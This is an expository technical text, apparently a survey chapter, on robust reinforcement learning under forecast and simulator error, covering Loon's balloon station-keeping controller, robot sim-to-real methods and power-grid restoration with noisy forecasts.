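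$$\hat w = f + \rho\,(w_0 - f_0), \qquad \sigma = \sigma_0\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the forecast errors in the two places. It falls with distance and with the age of the measurement. If the measured wind is 3 metres per second stronger than forecast, the forecast at an altitude with $\rho = 0.8$ is raised by 2.4 metres per second, and its uncertainty falls to 60% of the usual value. At $\rho = 0.2$ the correction is only 0.6, and the uncertainty falls only to 98%. Loon's software combined many measurements, including those from nearby balloons, and reduced the error of the immediate forecast by more than 75%.

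The neural network received the corrected winds, their uncertainty and a few facts about the balloon. It could therefore treat two altitudes with the same predicted wind differently, for example by sending the balloon to the less certain one to see whether the wind there was better. The policy learned from its rewards how cautious or exploratory to be, whereas the uncertainty sets in earlier sections make a policy prepare for the worst case in the set.

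The uncertainty input shows which altitudes the balloon has checked recently, but not whether the day's forecast is unusually bad. With fixed settings for the Gaussian process, $\sigma$ depends on where the balloon has measured the wind, not on the values it measured. A forecast that turns out to be wrong by 15 metres per second therefore leaves the same uncertainty at other altitudes as one that is wrong by 1.

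### Training in winds that differ from the forecast

The training simulator needed two versions of the wind: a forecast for the controller and an "actual" wind to move the balloon. If the two had been the same, every forecast would have been perfect and the network would have learned to rely on it completely. Loon's engineers used a reconstruction of historical weather as the forecast and added random noise to it to produce the actual wind. The noise also restored some of the small, rapid variations that the reconstruction smooths away. With fresh noise, a single historical day can provide any number of training flights.

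At each step, the network earned the full reward if the balloon was within 50 km of its station. Outside that range, according to *How to Drive a Balloon*, the reward halved with every further 100 km, so the network still earned more by steering a distant balloon closer. The network was trained with a form of Q-learning that estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. The standard form of this method still picks the action with the best average, so estimating the range does not make the policy cautious.

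Training took weeks and covered tens of millions of simulated flight hours, but each decision in flight then required only one quick pass through the network. How well the network uses forecasts depends largely on the size and pattern of the noise in the simulator. If the noise is too weak, the network learns to rely on forecasts that will turn out to be wrong, and if it is too strong, the network learns to ignore forecasts that would have helped. The simulator cannot show whether the noise is too weak or too strong, because it contains only the noise that the designers put in.

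### Flights against StationSeeker

The baseline was StationSeeker, a controller that Loon's engineers had refined by hand over several years. It scores every altitude the balloon can reach. If the wind at an altitude is known well, the score depends on how useful that wind is. If the wind is unknown, the altitude gets a fixed score. With a fixed score of 0.5, for example, the balloon stays in a known wind that scores 0.6 but leaves one that scores 0.4 to look for something better. A wind is useful if it blows towards the station when the balloon is far away, or if it is slow when the balloon is close.

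StationSeeker also used the Gaussian process's uncertainty, so comparing it with the neural network tests a hand-written rule against a learned one and cannot show how much the uncertainty input contributed to the result.

AI Business reports that StationSeeker kept balloons within 50 km of the target 40.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.1% for the learned controller, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. These are evidently simulation results, because the gap in the main flight test was smaller. The first flight test, over Peru in July 2019, used one balloon with each controller. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, but a single pair of balloons in slightly different winds is weak evidence.

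The second test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific. The learned controller flew balloons for nearly 3,000 hours in total, an average of about three balloons at a time. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, it stayed in range 7% more often than StationSeeker and used 4 watts less power. The 7% is well below the simulated improvement, whether it means percentage points or a relative gain. One likely reason is that StationSeeker was already known to do very well in this location.

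According to Candido, StationSeeker headed quickly for the centre, often overshot and had to turn back, while the learned controller drifted slowly within the permitted circle and tried less often to reach the centre. This saved power for when it had to return from outside the circle.

These flights show that the artificial noise was close enough to real forecast errors for the policy to work in real winds, which simulation alone could not show. This evidence applies mainly to the tropics. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary on the Nature paper, Osprey points out that the opposing winds a balloon needs are less reliable elsewhere. Unusual disturbances from higher latitudes probably also helped during the test. The controller might therefore do worse in other places.

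Loon put the learned controller into regular service, including over Kenya. Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it was closing the company. In a statement quoted by SpaceNews, Loon's chief executive said that the company had not found a way to get costs low enough for a sustainable business. The last balloon flew that May, according to X's *The Loon Collection*, which makes data from nearly 2,100 flights public. Researchers still use the learned controller as a benchmark. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) introduces an open simulator that Google released in 2022 with both controllers.

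### Protecting the balloon and keeping its position

Loon surrounded the neural network with a safety layer that could override its commands. The open simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment, includes a layer of this kind. If the battery falls below 2.5% of its capacity, the layer blocks the pump until the charge is back above 5%. According to the simulator's documentation, the layer also guards against flying too low and against too much or too little pressure in the envelope, but extreme conditions can still destroy the balloon.

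The real balloons had further safeguards on board. A balloon that lost contact with the ground kept its last instructed altitude and prevented excess pressure, then began to descend after a set period without contact, such as three hours. Loon also treated large storms as temporary no-fly zones, which its controllers tried to avoid by rising or by choosing another wind.

These safeguards protect the equipment and people below, but they do not keep the balloon near its station. They can even make that harder, because the balloon cannot sink to a better wind while they block its pump.

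A useful worst-case guarantee for station-keeping would be hard to obtain. An uncertainty set wide enough for ordinary forecast errors would let the imaginary opponent turn every light wind against the balloon. The balloon would then leave the circle under any policy, so the max-min objective could hardly distinguish good policies from bad ones. Real winds can be just as unfavorable. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of 10,000 forecasts sampled for the southwestern United States in October 2023 contained no opposing winds. In more detailed winds built from weather-balloon measurements, the figure was still 38%. Training for average performance, as Bellemare and colleagues did, is sensible when no policy can succeed in the worst case. Guarantees are better suited to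 hard limits on pressure and battery charge.

### Other balloons and other forecasts

Schuler and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory trained a controller for solar-heated balloons that fly for less than a day. Their simulator also gives the controller different winds from those that move the balloon, but the differences come from real measurements instead of random noise. The controller receives a standard weather reconstruction, while the balloon moves in winds interpolated from the readings of instruments that weather stations send up twice a day. Schuler and colleagues argue that simple noise is unrealistic because the real wind can blow opposite to the forecast at one altitude and match it at another.

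The balloons stayed within 50 km 20% of the time in January, 39% in April, 51% in July and 31% in October. July had the most opposing winds. January had slightly more than April, but its balloons were in range only about half as often, so the variety of winds is not the only factor. Forecast quality probably matters too. On one January day, at one altitude, the two versions of the wind differed in direction by an average of 62 degrees, compared with 14 degrees on a day in July. In preliminary runs with perfect forecasts, a flight in varied winds was much more likely to stay in range throughout.

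A learned controller that uses forecasts directly has also flown a balloon outdoors. *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* (Jeger, Lawrance et al., 2023) describes a network that takes local wind measurements and a compressed large-scale weather forecast as input, and steers the balloon to a target rather than keeping it near one. In 30 trials in an artificial wind field inside a 3.5-metre cube, the balloon came within a median of 23 cm of the target. In six outdoor flights of about 10 km, it missed by an average of 360 metres. These flights show that the method works outside a simulator, but six are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

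Accounting for forecast uncertainty can also help before launch. Balloon operators have to notify air traffic services days ahead. *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, chooses the launch site using ensemble forecasts, which are groups of forecasts that represent the range of possible weather. This improved the choice of site for launches 24 to 72 hours ahead.

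### Planning against learning

Bellemare and colleagues wrote that forecast errors, sparse measurements and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control. Loon's early planners had searched through possible sequences of altitude changes over the next eight to ten hours, treating the predicted winds as certain. Alexander and colleagues report that the resulting plans often failed after small changes in the wind.

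*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim again in the open simulator. Its planner also treats its winds as certain, but it plans 12 hours ahead and replans every 72 minutes. It starts from the best of about 100 rough plans and improves it step by step, using the simulator's equations to calculate how a small change in each action would alter the balloon's distance from the station. Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Loon's learned controller, a gain of 1.8 hours a day. It also had fewer battery violations, about 9 per flight compared with 22. It needed roughly 120 times as much computation per step, but each step still took only 0.13 seconds.

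The planner had to replan often to beat the learned controller. When it replanned only every 576 minutes, it did worse. The planner did better with a single column of winds, corrected by the Gaussian process and assumed constant over the whole plan, than with an uncorrected forecast of how the winds would change across space and time. Combining the correction with the full forecast was only marginally better than using the corrected column. The planner beat the learned controller even with the crudest model of the balloon's physics, so the result does not depend on having the simulator's exact equations.

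However, part of the planner's lead may come from the change of simulator rather than from any general advantage over learning. Loon's network was trained in the company's own simulator, and the open one generates winds differently. With further training, the network reportedly reaches between 34% and 38%, which would remove much of the gap. The planner has also never flown a real balloon, while the learned controller has flown them for thousands of hours.

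Pasetsky and colleagues then made the forecasts worse by multiplying the noise in the simulated winds. The planner's advantage shrank, and at about three times the normal noise the learned controller performed better. The researchers suggest that the planner does worse because it treats every predicted wind as accurate. The learned controller may be less affected because it caps extreme wind speeds before processing them, so that they resemble winds from its training.

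The uncertainty input is an unlikely explanation. By the formula above, if the settings of the Gaussian process stay fixed, the reported uncertainty does not rise when all forecasts become three times worse. The planner did not use the uncertainty and still won at normal noise levels, which suggests that the corrected winds matter more than the error bars around them. Pasetsky and colleagues propose adding the uncertainty to the planner. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without the uncertainty input at several noise levels, and to let the Gaussian process adjust its error estimate to the day's forecasts.

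## Training robot controllers against simulator error

Loon's engineers added noise to the simulated wind because every forecast would otherwise have been perfect. Robot simulators are similarly too exact, since they model one specific body and the real robot's body is always a little different. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) lists the differences between the simulated and real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. The simulated robot weighs 12 kg, but the real one may weigh between 10 and 14 kg. Its motors may be 20% stronger or weaker than specified, and its sensor readings, which are instant in simulation, may arrive up to 40 milliseconds late. The controller acts 33 times a second, so a reading can be more than one step old.

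### Averaging over random simulators

The usual remedy for simulator error is domain randomization. The designer chooses which simulator parameters may be wrong and sets a range for each. Before every training episode, the program sets these parameters to new values drawn from their ranges. Training then raises the policy's average return over all the draws.

Suppose a robot can walk with long or short strides, and earns the following returns in three simulators:

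| | Light robot | Nominal robot | Heavy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Short strides | 70 | 65 | 60 |

Long strides earn more than short strides in the nominal simulator, and they also earn more on average, 70 to 65. In the worst case, short strides earn more, 60 to 20. If the designer adds an even heavier robot, on which long strides earn 0 and short strides earn 55, the average falls to 52.5 for long strides and 62.5 for short strides, so short strides become better on average too. The choice of which robots to include therefore acts as a set of probabilities, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

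Choosing the range can be hard. Zhang and colleagues randomized the gain of the A1's motor controllers, which determines how strongly a motor pulls towards its target angle. A wide range kept the policy from learning even in simulation, while with a narrow range the policy learned but did not work on the real robot.

### The worst of three simulators

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, apply the robust Bellman equation to a short list of simulators. Their robot acts only in the nominal simulator. For each recorded state $s$ and action $a$, the program also computes the next state $s'_i$ in each of three simulators, for example with three different pole lengths. The network that estimates Q-values then learns towards the target

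$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2,3} Q(s'_i, a'_i)$$

where $a'_i$ is the policy's action in $s'_i$. If the three next states are worth 8, 7 and 2, the target uses 2. A "soft-robust" version uses their average, about 5.7. Both versions need a simulator that can start from any recorded state with changed parameters. As with the storms, the minimum can come from a different simulator at every step, so the imaginary opponent may change the pole's length in mid-swing.

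Mankowitz and colleagues tested the policies on nine simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, running and hopping. In each task, they changed one length or mass and tested each policy on three values not used in training. The worst-case version beat ordinary training on all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat ordinary training on eight, but did not outperform the worst-case version.

Most of these tests fall outside the scope of the max-min objective, since only three of the 27 test values lie within the range of the training set. The walking robot, for example, was trained with thighs of 0.225 to 0.25 metres and tested with thighs of 0.35 to 0.40 metres. The results are therefore evidence that preparing for small changes can help with larger ones, though no theorem in the paper guarantees this.

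The set-up also favoured the robust methods because ordinary training used the nominal simulator, which always had the smallest change and so was as far as possible from the test values. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal pole length to the middle or the end of the set, all three methods balanced the pole about equally well. On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, the worst-case version still performed clearly best with the nominal simulator in the middle.

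Giving ordinary training three times as many episodes did not help, which suggests that the robust versions did not win because they saw more data. Domain randomization over the same three simulators also did significantly worse than both robust versions on the pole and the pendulum. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to their adversarial objectives, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the soft-robust version optimizes an average, like domain randomization. It averages over the three simulators at every step, while domain randomization keeps one simulator for a whole episode, and this difference may matter more. The comparison also used a weak form of domain randomization, which normally draws from a continuous range rather than three fixed values.

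### Penalizing steep values

Zhang and colleagues train in a single simulator and allow for small errors around it. Let $J(w)$ be the expected value of the next state when the transition model has parameters $w$, and let $\bar w$ be the nominal parameters. If the error can be at most $\alpha$ in size, a first-order approximation gives

$$\min_{\|\tilde w\|\le \alpha} J(\bar w+\tilde w)\;\approx\; J(\bar w)-\alpha\,\|\nabla_w J(\bar w)\|$$

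A penalty on the slope thus replaces the search for the worst model. If the value falls by 0.5 for every 0.01 of extra friction, the slope is 50, and an $\alpha$ of 0.02 gives a penalty of 1. The learner subtracts this penalty from its target, so it avoids situations in which a small error would greatly reduce the value.

Zhang and colleagues derive a more cautious rule. It computes the penalty separately for each possible next state and adds these penalties up, so each next state gets its own worst-case parameters. If all states had the same positive value, errors in the parameters would make no difference, yet the printed formula would still apply a penalty.

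The learner also needs no information about friction. In the experiments, $w$ is the average next state, and the set contains small displacements of it. The adversarial version makes the set widest in the directions that affect the value most. In an illustration with a particle on a plane, the value's sensitivities to friction in two directions are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, and the set becomes an ellipse with those half-widths instead of a circle of radius 1. At the same $\alpha$, the ellipse lies entirely inside the circle, so it shifts the emphasis between the parameters and also makes the set smaller, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as extending the range of the more sensitive parameter. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each method in the experiments.

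They tested the policies on six simulated tasks, with four parameters for each. The score is the return in the worst tenth of episodes (the 10th percentile), averaged over the whole range of the parameter, with a maximum of 1,000. The baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. These are some of the results, including two that went against the adversarial set:

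| Task and parameter | Value in training | Range in tests | SAC | SAC with adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walk, ground friction | 1.5 | 0.1 to 4.5 | 684 | 970 |
| Four-legged walk, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.0 | 493 | 572 |
| Pole swing-up, pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 | 155 | 193 |
| Two-legged stand, joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 | 607 | 515 |
| Four-legged run, ground friction | 1.5 | 0.1 to 4.5 | 654 | 537 |

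The adversarial set had the best average rank on four tasks. It tied for first on the four-legged run and came second on the two-legged walk, behind a simple penalty on the size of the network's weights, which is unrelated to model error. Its winning margins varied widely. On the pole task with a changed mass, both methods mostly failed.

A real robot probably differs from its simulator in several ways at once. When Zhang and colleagues changed all four parameters together, the adversarial set improved the score by only 2% to 5% on the three tasks they tested. The results for the pole are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because every method scored above 850 with all four parameters changed, far higher than when only the mass changed.

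### Learning a pessimistic model

The learner can also build the unfavourable simulator itself. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, do this with RMBPO, which extends an existing method called MBPO. MBPO learns a neural-network model of the robot from experience and trains the policy on imagined runs of that model. RMBPO adds a second network that takes the model's prediction $p$ and changes it to a worse one, $g$. In effect, this network minimizes

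$$D(g\,\|\,p) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The first term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, keeps $g$ close to $p$. The second rewards predictions that are bad for the policy. The policy then learns from the altered predictions. Training alternates among the two networks and the policy.

Suppose the model predicts a speed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each unit of speed is worth $v$. Lowering the predicted speed by $d$ adds $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the first term and takes $\eta v d$ off the second, so the best choice is $d = \eta v \sigma^2$. The prediction therefore becomes more pessimistic where speed is worth more and where the model predicts more noise. The divergence at this choice, $\eta^2v^2\sigma^2/2$, differs from state to state, so $\eta$ does not set a fixed radius for the uncertainty set.

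In a simulated one-legged hopper, the second network made the torso rotate faster, the leg joints rotate more slowly and the robot move forward more slowly, all of which make the robot harder to control or less successful. Herremans and colleagues then ran tests in which they changed the mass of a pendulum, and the torso mass and ground friction of the hopper and a two-legged walker. RMBPO did better than MBPO in most of these tests, though each method had only three training runs. It often did worse than RARL, an adversarial method from 2017 that disturbs the simulator itself during training. RMBPO's main advantage is that it doesn't need this access to the simulator, but working without it seems to make RMBPO somewhat less robust.

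*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) learns from a fixed dataset, without a simulator. It is a version of SAC that uses the worst next-state distribution within a Kullback-Leibler distance $\delta$ of the nominal one. The formula from the storm section reduces the search for that distribution to finding one Lagrange multiplier for each state and action. Finding millions of multipliers separately would take too long, so DR-SAC trains a network to supply them. This cut the training time by more than 98% without making the policy less robust.

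The dataset itself poses another problem. In a continuous problem it usually contains only one next state for each state and action. If that state is worth $V$, the formula becomes

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\,\{V - \beta\delta\} = V$$

and the penalty for uncertainty disappears. DR-SAC therefore first trains a generative model, which can produce many plausible next states for the same action.

In a simulated moon landing with engine power changed by 20%, DR-SAC earned a reward of 240, while SAC and the other methods earned less than 180. With 30% less power, it earned 9.8 times as much as SAC, presumably because SAC's reward had dropped almost to zero. On a pendulum whose length was off by 20%, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC. On a running robot with up to 50% more or less damping in its back, DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 while SAC's fell below 5,950, a gap of about 6%. DR-SAC took 2 to 2.5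 times as long to train as SAC. The only earlier robust method for this setting took up to 23 times as long as DR-SAC. It also failed on two of the five tasks even when the environment was unchanged, probably because the dataset did not suit it.

Neither method's uncertainty set matches the errors in these tests very well. In a deterministic simulator, a heavier robot reaches a next state that the nominal robot never reaches, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is infinite and no set of finite size contains the heavier robot. Herremans and colleagues added random noise to the actions because their set would not be well defined otherwise, and in DR-SAC some of the spread in next states comes from the generative model. These sets make the policy avoid states where a small error would lose a lot of reward. That evidently helps with changed masses and engines too, although the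 worst-case guarantee does not cover such changes.

### Cancelling the error during operation

All of these methods fix the policy before use. Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, instead measure the model's error while the robot is running and correct for it. L1 adaptive control is an established technique that engineers have tested on aircraft, including a Learjet. The correction works as follows:

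1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A predictor uses the learned model to calculate the next state.
3. The controller compares the prediction with the observed state and estimates what disturbance would explain the difference.
4. A filter smooths this estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from the next action.

Suppose a worn motor always moves a joint 0.3 units less than the model predicts. If the filter closes half of the remaining gap at each step, the controller adds 0.15 to the action, then 0.225, then about 0.26. A faster filter would correct the error sooner but react more to noise. The controller can cancel only errors that its motors can counteract, so if something pushes a joint that has no motor, the controller can measure the error but not remove it.

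The technique requires a model in which the effect of an action is proportional to its size, which neural networks do not provide. Sung and colleagues therefore replace the network with a linear approximation around the current action and compute a new one whenever the approximation differs from the network by more than a tolerance $\epsilon_a$. After the first step, the error in the estimated disturbance is at most about $2\epsilon_a$, plus a term that shrinks as the time step gets shorter.

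The method does not require an uncertainty set, so the designer does not have to guess which parameters are wrong. The designer chooses the filter and the tolerance, and the theory assumes a known bound on the learned model's error.

On a simulated running robot, the correction raised the average return of an existing method from 2,367 to 2,589 without noise, from 1,920 to 2,516 with noisy actions, and from 1,419 to 1,906 with noisy observations. These averages vary a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of roughly 500 to 1,300. In another test, Sung and colleagues trained the policy without noise and applied the correction only when testing it with noise. The hopper's return with noisy actions rose from 199 to 623, but a swimming robot's return with noisy observations fell slightly, from 338 to 331.

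None of these tests changed the robot's mass or friction. Such a change should suit the method best, because the error persists long enough for the filter to learn it. Noise that changes independently at every step is harder to cancel, since the last error gives no information about the next. Some of the gain probably came from correcting the learned model's own errors. The correction cannot fix a bad policy, and one simulated walker scored about −7 with or without it.

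### How large should the set be?

Zhang and colleagues increase $\alpha$ until performance in the nominal simulator starts to drop. This rule is practical, but it doesn't measure how wrong the simulator is, so two robots with the same nominal simulator would get the same $\alpha$ even if one had been built far less precisely.

When the uncertainty set covers a physical parameter, such as pole length, the designer can at least compare it with measurements. Mankowitz and colleagues varied the longest pole in their training set and tested the policy on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres. The policy was nearly optimal when the longest training pole was close to the test lengths. When the longest training pole was 3.5 metres, the policy performed worse, presumably because it had been trained for a pole much longer than any in the test, but it still outperformed a policy trained in the ordinary way.

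A Kullback-Leibler radius is harder to interpret because the physical error it corresponds to depends on the amount of noise. If the predicted position of a foot has a standard deviation of 1 cm, shifting it by 1 cm gives a divergence of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1 mm, the same shift gives a divergence of 50.

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small radius and enlarge it as training proceeds. With a small fixed radius, their simulated hopper could not cope with disturbances, and with a large one it became too cautious. Their method changes the radius $\epsilon$ after each round of training by

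$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + h\left(2\alpha(\epsilon_{\text{target}}-\epsilon_t) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta_t\right)$$

Here $h$ is a step size, $\alpha$ sets the pace, and $\bar\beta_t$ is the average, from the Kullback-Leibler formula, of the rate at which the robust value falls as the radius grows. The set therefore expands quickly when a larger radius lowers the robust value only slightly, and slowly when it lowers it a lot. Satheesh and colleagues report returns 24.1% higher on average under various disturbances than with fixed radii or simpler schedules.

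By itself, the update rule stops short of its target. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha = 5$, a target of 0.5 and an average price that settles at 0.01, the two terms balance at a radius of about 0.4. The price is measured in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten raises it tenfold without changing the task. In this example, the set would then never grow beyond zero unless the designer also adjusted $\alpha$. The designer therefore has to choose a pace and a target instead of a radius, which may be easier but still takes judgement.

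### One policy for many sets

The designer can also postpone choosing the uncertainty set until after training. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) train a single policy that receives the set as an input, given as a centre and a width for each parameter. The policy can then act more cautiously when the set is larger.

SIRSA shrinks the set of possible simulator parameters during deployment. In training, where the true parameters are known, several networks learn to estimate them from recent observations. In deployment, the average of the networks' estimates becomes the set's new centre, and the disagreement between them determines its new width. The policy maximizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the fraction of parameter values in the set that give the lowest returns.

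One of the tasks shows why both parts are useful. A robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts all sizes. Neither the size of the peg nor the distance each command moves the arm is known in advance. The controller can estimate the distance from a few movements, but it can find out the size only by trying a box. The sensible policy is therefore to learn how far commands move the arm and be cautious about the size of the peg.

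Xie and colleagues compared SIRSA with several methods on uncertainty sets that were new to the policies. One was EPOpt, a form of domain randomization that trains only on the worst share of the random simulators. The table shows the lowest return among 50 parameter values drawn from each set, averaged over 20 sets:

| Method | Running robot | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, trained for the full range | 2,272 | 43.2 |
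| EPOpt, given the set as an input | 3,806 | 70.6 |
| Estimating the parameters, maximizing the average | 3,774 | 73.7 |
| Averaging the actions for five guesses | 3,988 | 45.2 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 | 83.4 |
| Policy that knows the true parameters | 4,246 | 78.2 |

Among the methods that weren't given the true parameters, averaging the actions for five guesses at them came second to SIRSA on the running robot. This method involves no robust training. It did badly with the peg, probably because averaging a movement towards one box with a movement towards the other leads to neither box. All the methods did about equally well on a third task, which used a small four-legged robot with uncertain masses and failing legs.

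Training EPOpt for one very large set of parameters worked poorly even when the running robot's parameters could be anywhere in that set. EPOpt scored 1,516 in this case, compared with 3,360 when it was given the set as an input and 4,281 for SIRSA. One possible reason is that a learner that sees mostly the hardest simulators from the start never learns to run well in any of them. Growing the set gradually is meant to solve this same problem.

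Xie and colleagues also tested the policies with parameter sets that excluded the true values, which lay up to twice as far from the centre as the edge of the set. SIRSA and the method that only estimated the parameters lost performance more slowly than the methods that took the set as fixed, because their estimates could move outside the original set. This is an advantage over BUMEX, which pulls its estimates back into the candidate set even when values outside it fit the data better. However, SIRSA's estimating networks learned from simulators with known parameters, and they may fail on a robot with a kind of fault that no training simulator had.

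### The A1 on real ground

Only Zhang and colleagues tested their policies on a real robot, the A1. They trained policies in simulation to stand up and to walk, then ran each one 50 times on the robot without further training. In simulation, SAC learned both tasks almost perfectly with or without the adversarial set. On the robot, SAC without the set failed to stand, while the policy trained with the set stood as well as in simulation.

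Walking was much harder. The robot's estimates of its own position and speed were noisy and late, and the policy trained with SAC alone hardly moved the robot's legs. With the adversarial set, the robot repeatedly bent and moved all four legs and went faster, but it still did much worse than in simulation.

Domain randomization worked better than the adversarial set for walking. The policy trained in simulators with random masses, motor strengths, friction and sensor delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Training was slower, as Zhang and colleagues expected, but the policy worked better on the real robot. The adversarial set was good enough to replace randomization for standing.

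The delay may explain much of the difference. When a reading is late, the robot reacts to where it was a step ago, which is a different kind of error from a small displacement of the next state. The policy received its last three observations and actions, so training with random delays could teach it to recognize a delay and allow for it. The policy trained with the adversarial set received only instant readings, so it had no reason to learn this.

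The randomized policy also had better prior knowledge, because it was trained on the exact ranges that Zhang and colleagues list for the real robot, while the adversarial set used none of this information. The result therefore supports using good engineering knowledge when it is available more than it supports optimizing for average rather than worst-case performance in general. A worst-case method trained on simulators with the same delays might have done as well or better, but the experiment did not include one.

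Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that the adversarial set covers small errors and the designer can randomize over narrower ranges. That would make training easier in cases like the motor gain, where a wide range prevented learning and a controller trained on a narrow range did not transfer. They have not tested the combination on the robot.

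## Running power and hydrogen systems on forecasts of known error

In a simulated energy system, an experimenter can add an error of known size to a perfect forecast, give the result to both a learned controller and MPC, and see how much error each tolerates. Tests on robots can't show this, because nobody knows exactly how far a robot simulator is from the real robot. *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for a local power network that has lost its connection to the main grid.

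The network has 15 critical loads, a wind turbine, solar panels, a battery and a generator with limited fuel. Every five minutes of a six-hour outage, the controller decides how much of each load to supply and how to run the battery and generator. It earns a reward for each kilowatt supplied, weighted by the load's priority, and incurs a penalty 100 times as large for each kilowatt it later drops. The outage lasts only 72 steps, so supplying a load and dropping it later always scores worse than leaving it off.

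With this penalty, acting on an optimistic forecast can reduce the total reward. Suppose 60 steps remain and the forecast shows just enough wind to supply one more kilowatt of top-priority load. If the wind holds, supplying that kilowatt earns a reward of 60. If the controller has to drop it halfway, it earns 30 and incurs a penalty of 100, for a total of −70. An unbiased forecast is too high about half the time, so the kilowatt is worth −5 on average, but a planner that treats the forecast as certain values it at 60.

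### Making a forecast with a chosen error

The available data contained real wind and solar output but no forecasts. Zhang and colleagues therefore made forecasts by adding random errors to the real output $p_k$:

$$\hat p_k = p_k + c\sum_{i=1}^{k} \iota_i, \qquad \iota_i \sim N\Big(0,\; \varepsilon^2 \frac{\pi}{2T}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the plant's capacity and $T$ is 72. Because the errors accumulate, their average size $k$ steps ahead is $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/T}$ of capacity. At the 25% level, the forecast is off by about 10% of capacity one hour ahead and by 25% six hours ahead. A final step clips impossible values, such as negative output.

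After each step, the next forecast value moves by 90% of the gap between the newest output and its forecast, the value after that by 81%, and so on, with each share 0.9 times the one before. Most of the error in distant forecast values therefore remains. If the wind is now 40 kW below the original forecast, the updates have lowered the forecast for two hours later by only about 3 kW in response. Because the errors accumulate, the best correction would be the full 40 kW. A planner that kept its first forecast could make that correction by subtracting the current shortfall from later values, so MPC could have avoided some of its losses in these tests without any learning.

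Real forecasts, unlike these, can also be biased. The output data came from 37 consecutive days, while outages often follow storms, when wind forecasts are probably least accurate. Zhang and colleagues intend the artificial errors only for research and say a real operator would train on archived forecasts.

### Learned controllers against MPC in an outage

One version of MPC replanned at every step and treated the latest forecast as certain. Another also kept some generating capacity in reserve, and kept more at higher error levels. The learned controllers were neural networks that received forecasts for the next one, two, four or six hours. Each network trained first on an easier problem with perfect forecasts, then on the full problem at one error level. With perfect forecasts, this two-stage training scored 23, while three standard learning methods without the easier stage scored between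 −5 and 18.

In tests with perfect forecasts, MPC scored 27.6, the one-hour network 25.2 and the six-hour network 26.9. MPC still did better at a forecast error of 5%, but the networks did better when errors were large. When the wind fell short of the forecast, MPC had to drop loads it had already restored, even with a reserve. The networks had learned to restore loads more cautiously.

Voltages also stayed outside their permitted range for much longer under MPC. With perfect forecasts, the violations summed over the power network lasted 373 (apparently minutes) under MPC without a reserve and 9 to 17 under the learned controllers, so forecast error cannot explain the gap. MPC planned with a linear approximation of the power flow, while the learned controllers were trained in the same nonlinear simulator used for the tests. The violations were small, with voltages averaging about 0.947 of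 the nominal value against a lower limit of 0.95. But the restoration scores leave out the voltage penalty, so part of MPC's lead may come from power delivered below that limit.

The learned controllers do most of their computing before the outage. Training took about 17 hours, mostly on a single 36-core machine, and about 20 hours for a larger power network with 30 loads. After training, each decision takes one pass through the neural network, while MPC must solve a new optimization problem every five minutes.

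### Errors from 0 to 25%

*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, January 2026) reused the forecast generator and published scores for every error level. Its main learner used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that score better. The learner trained a separate network for each combination of error level and look-ahead.

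| Forecast error | Learner, 1 hour | Learner, 2 hours | Learner, 4 hours | Learner, 6 hours | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.53 | 18.94 | 19.98 |
| 5% | 18.65 | 18.59 | 18.54 | 18.56 | 18.63 |
| 10% | 16.63 | 18.29 | 18.19 | 15.81 | 17.28 |
| 15% | 18.63 | 17.58 | 16.65 | 15.79 | 15.10 |
| 20% | 18.48 | 17.96 | 16.68 | 15.19 | 14.57 |
| 25% | 16.70 | 16.64 | 16.27 | 14.07 | 12.86 |

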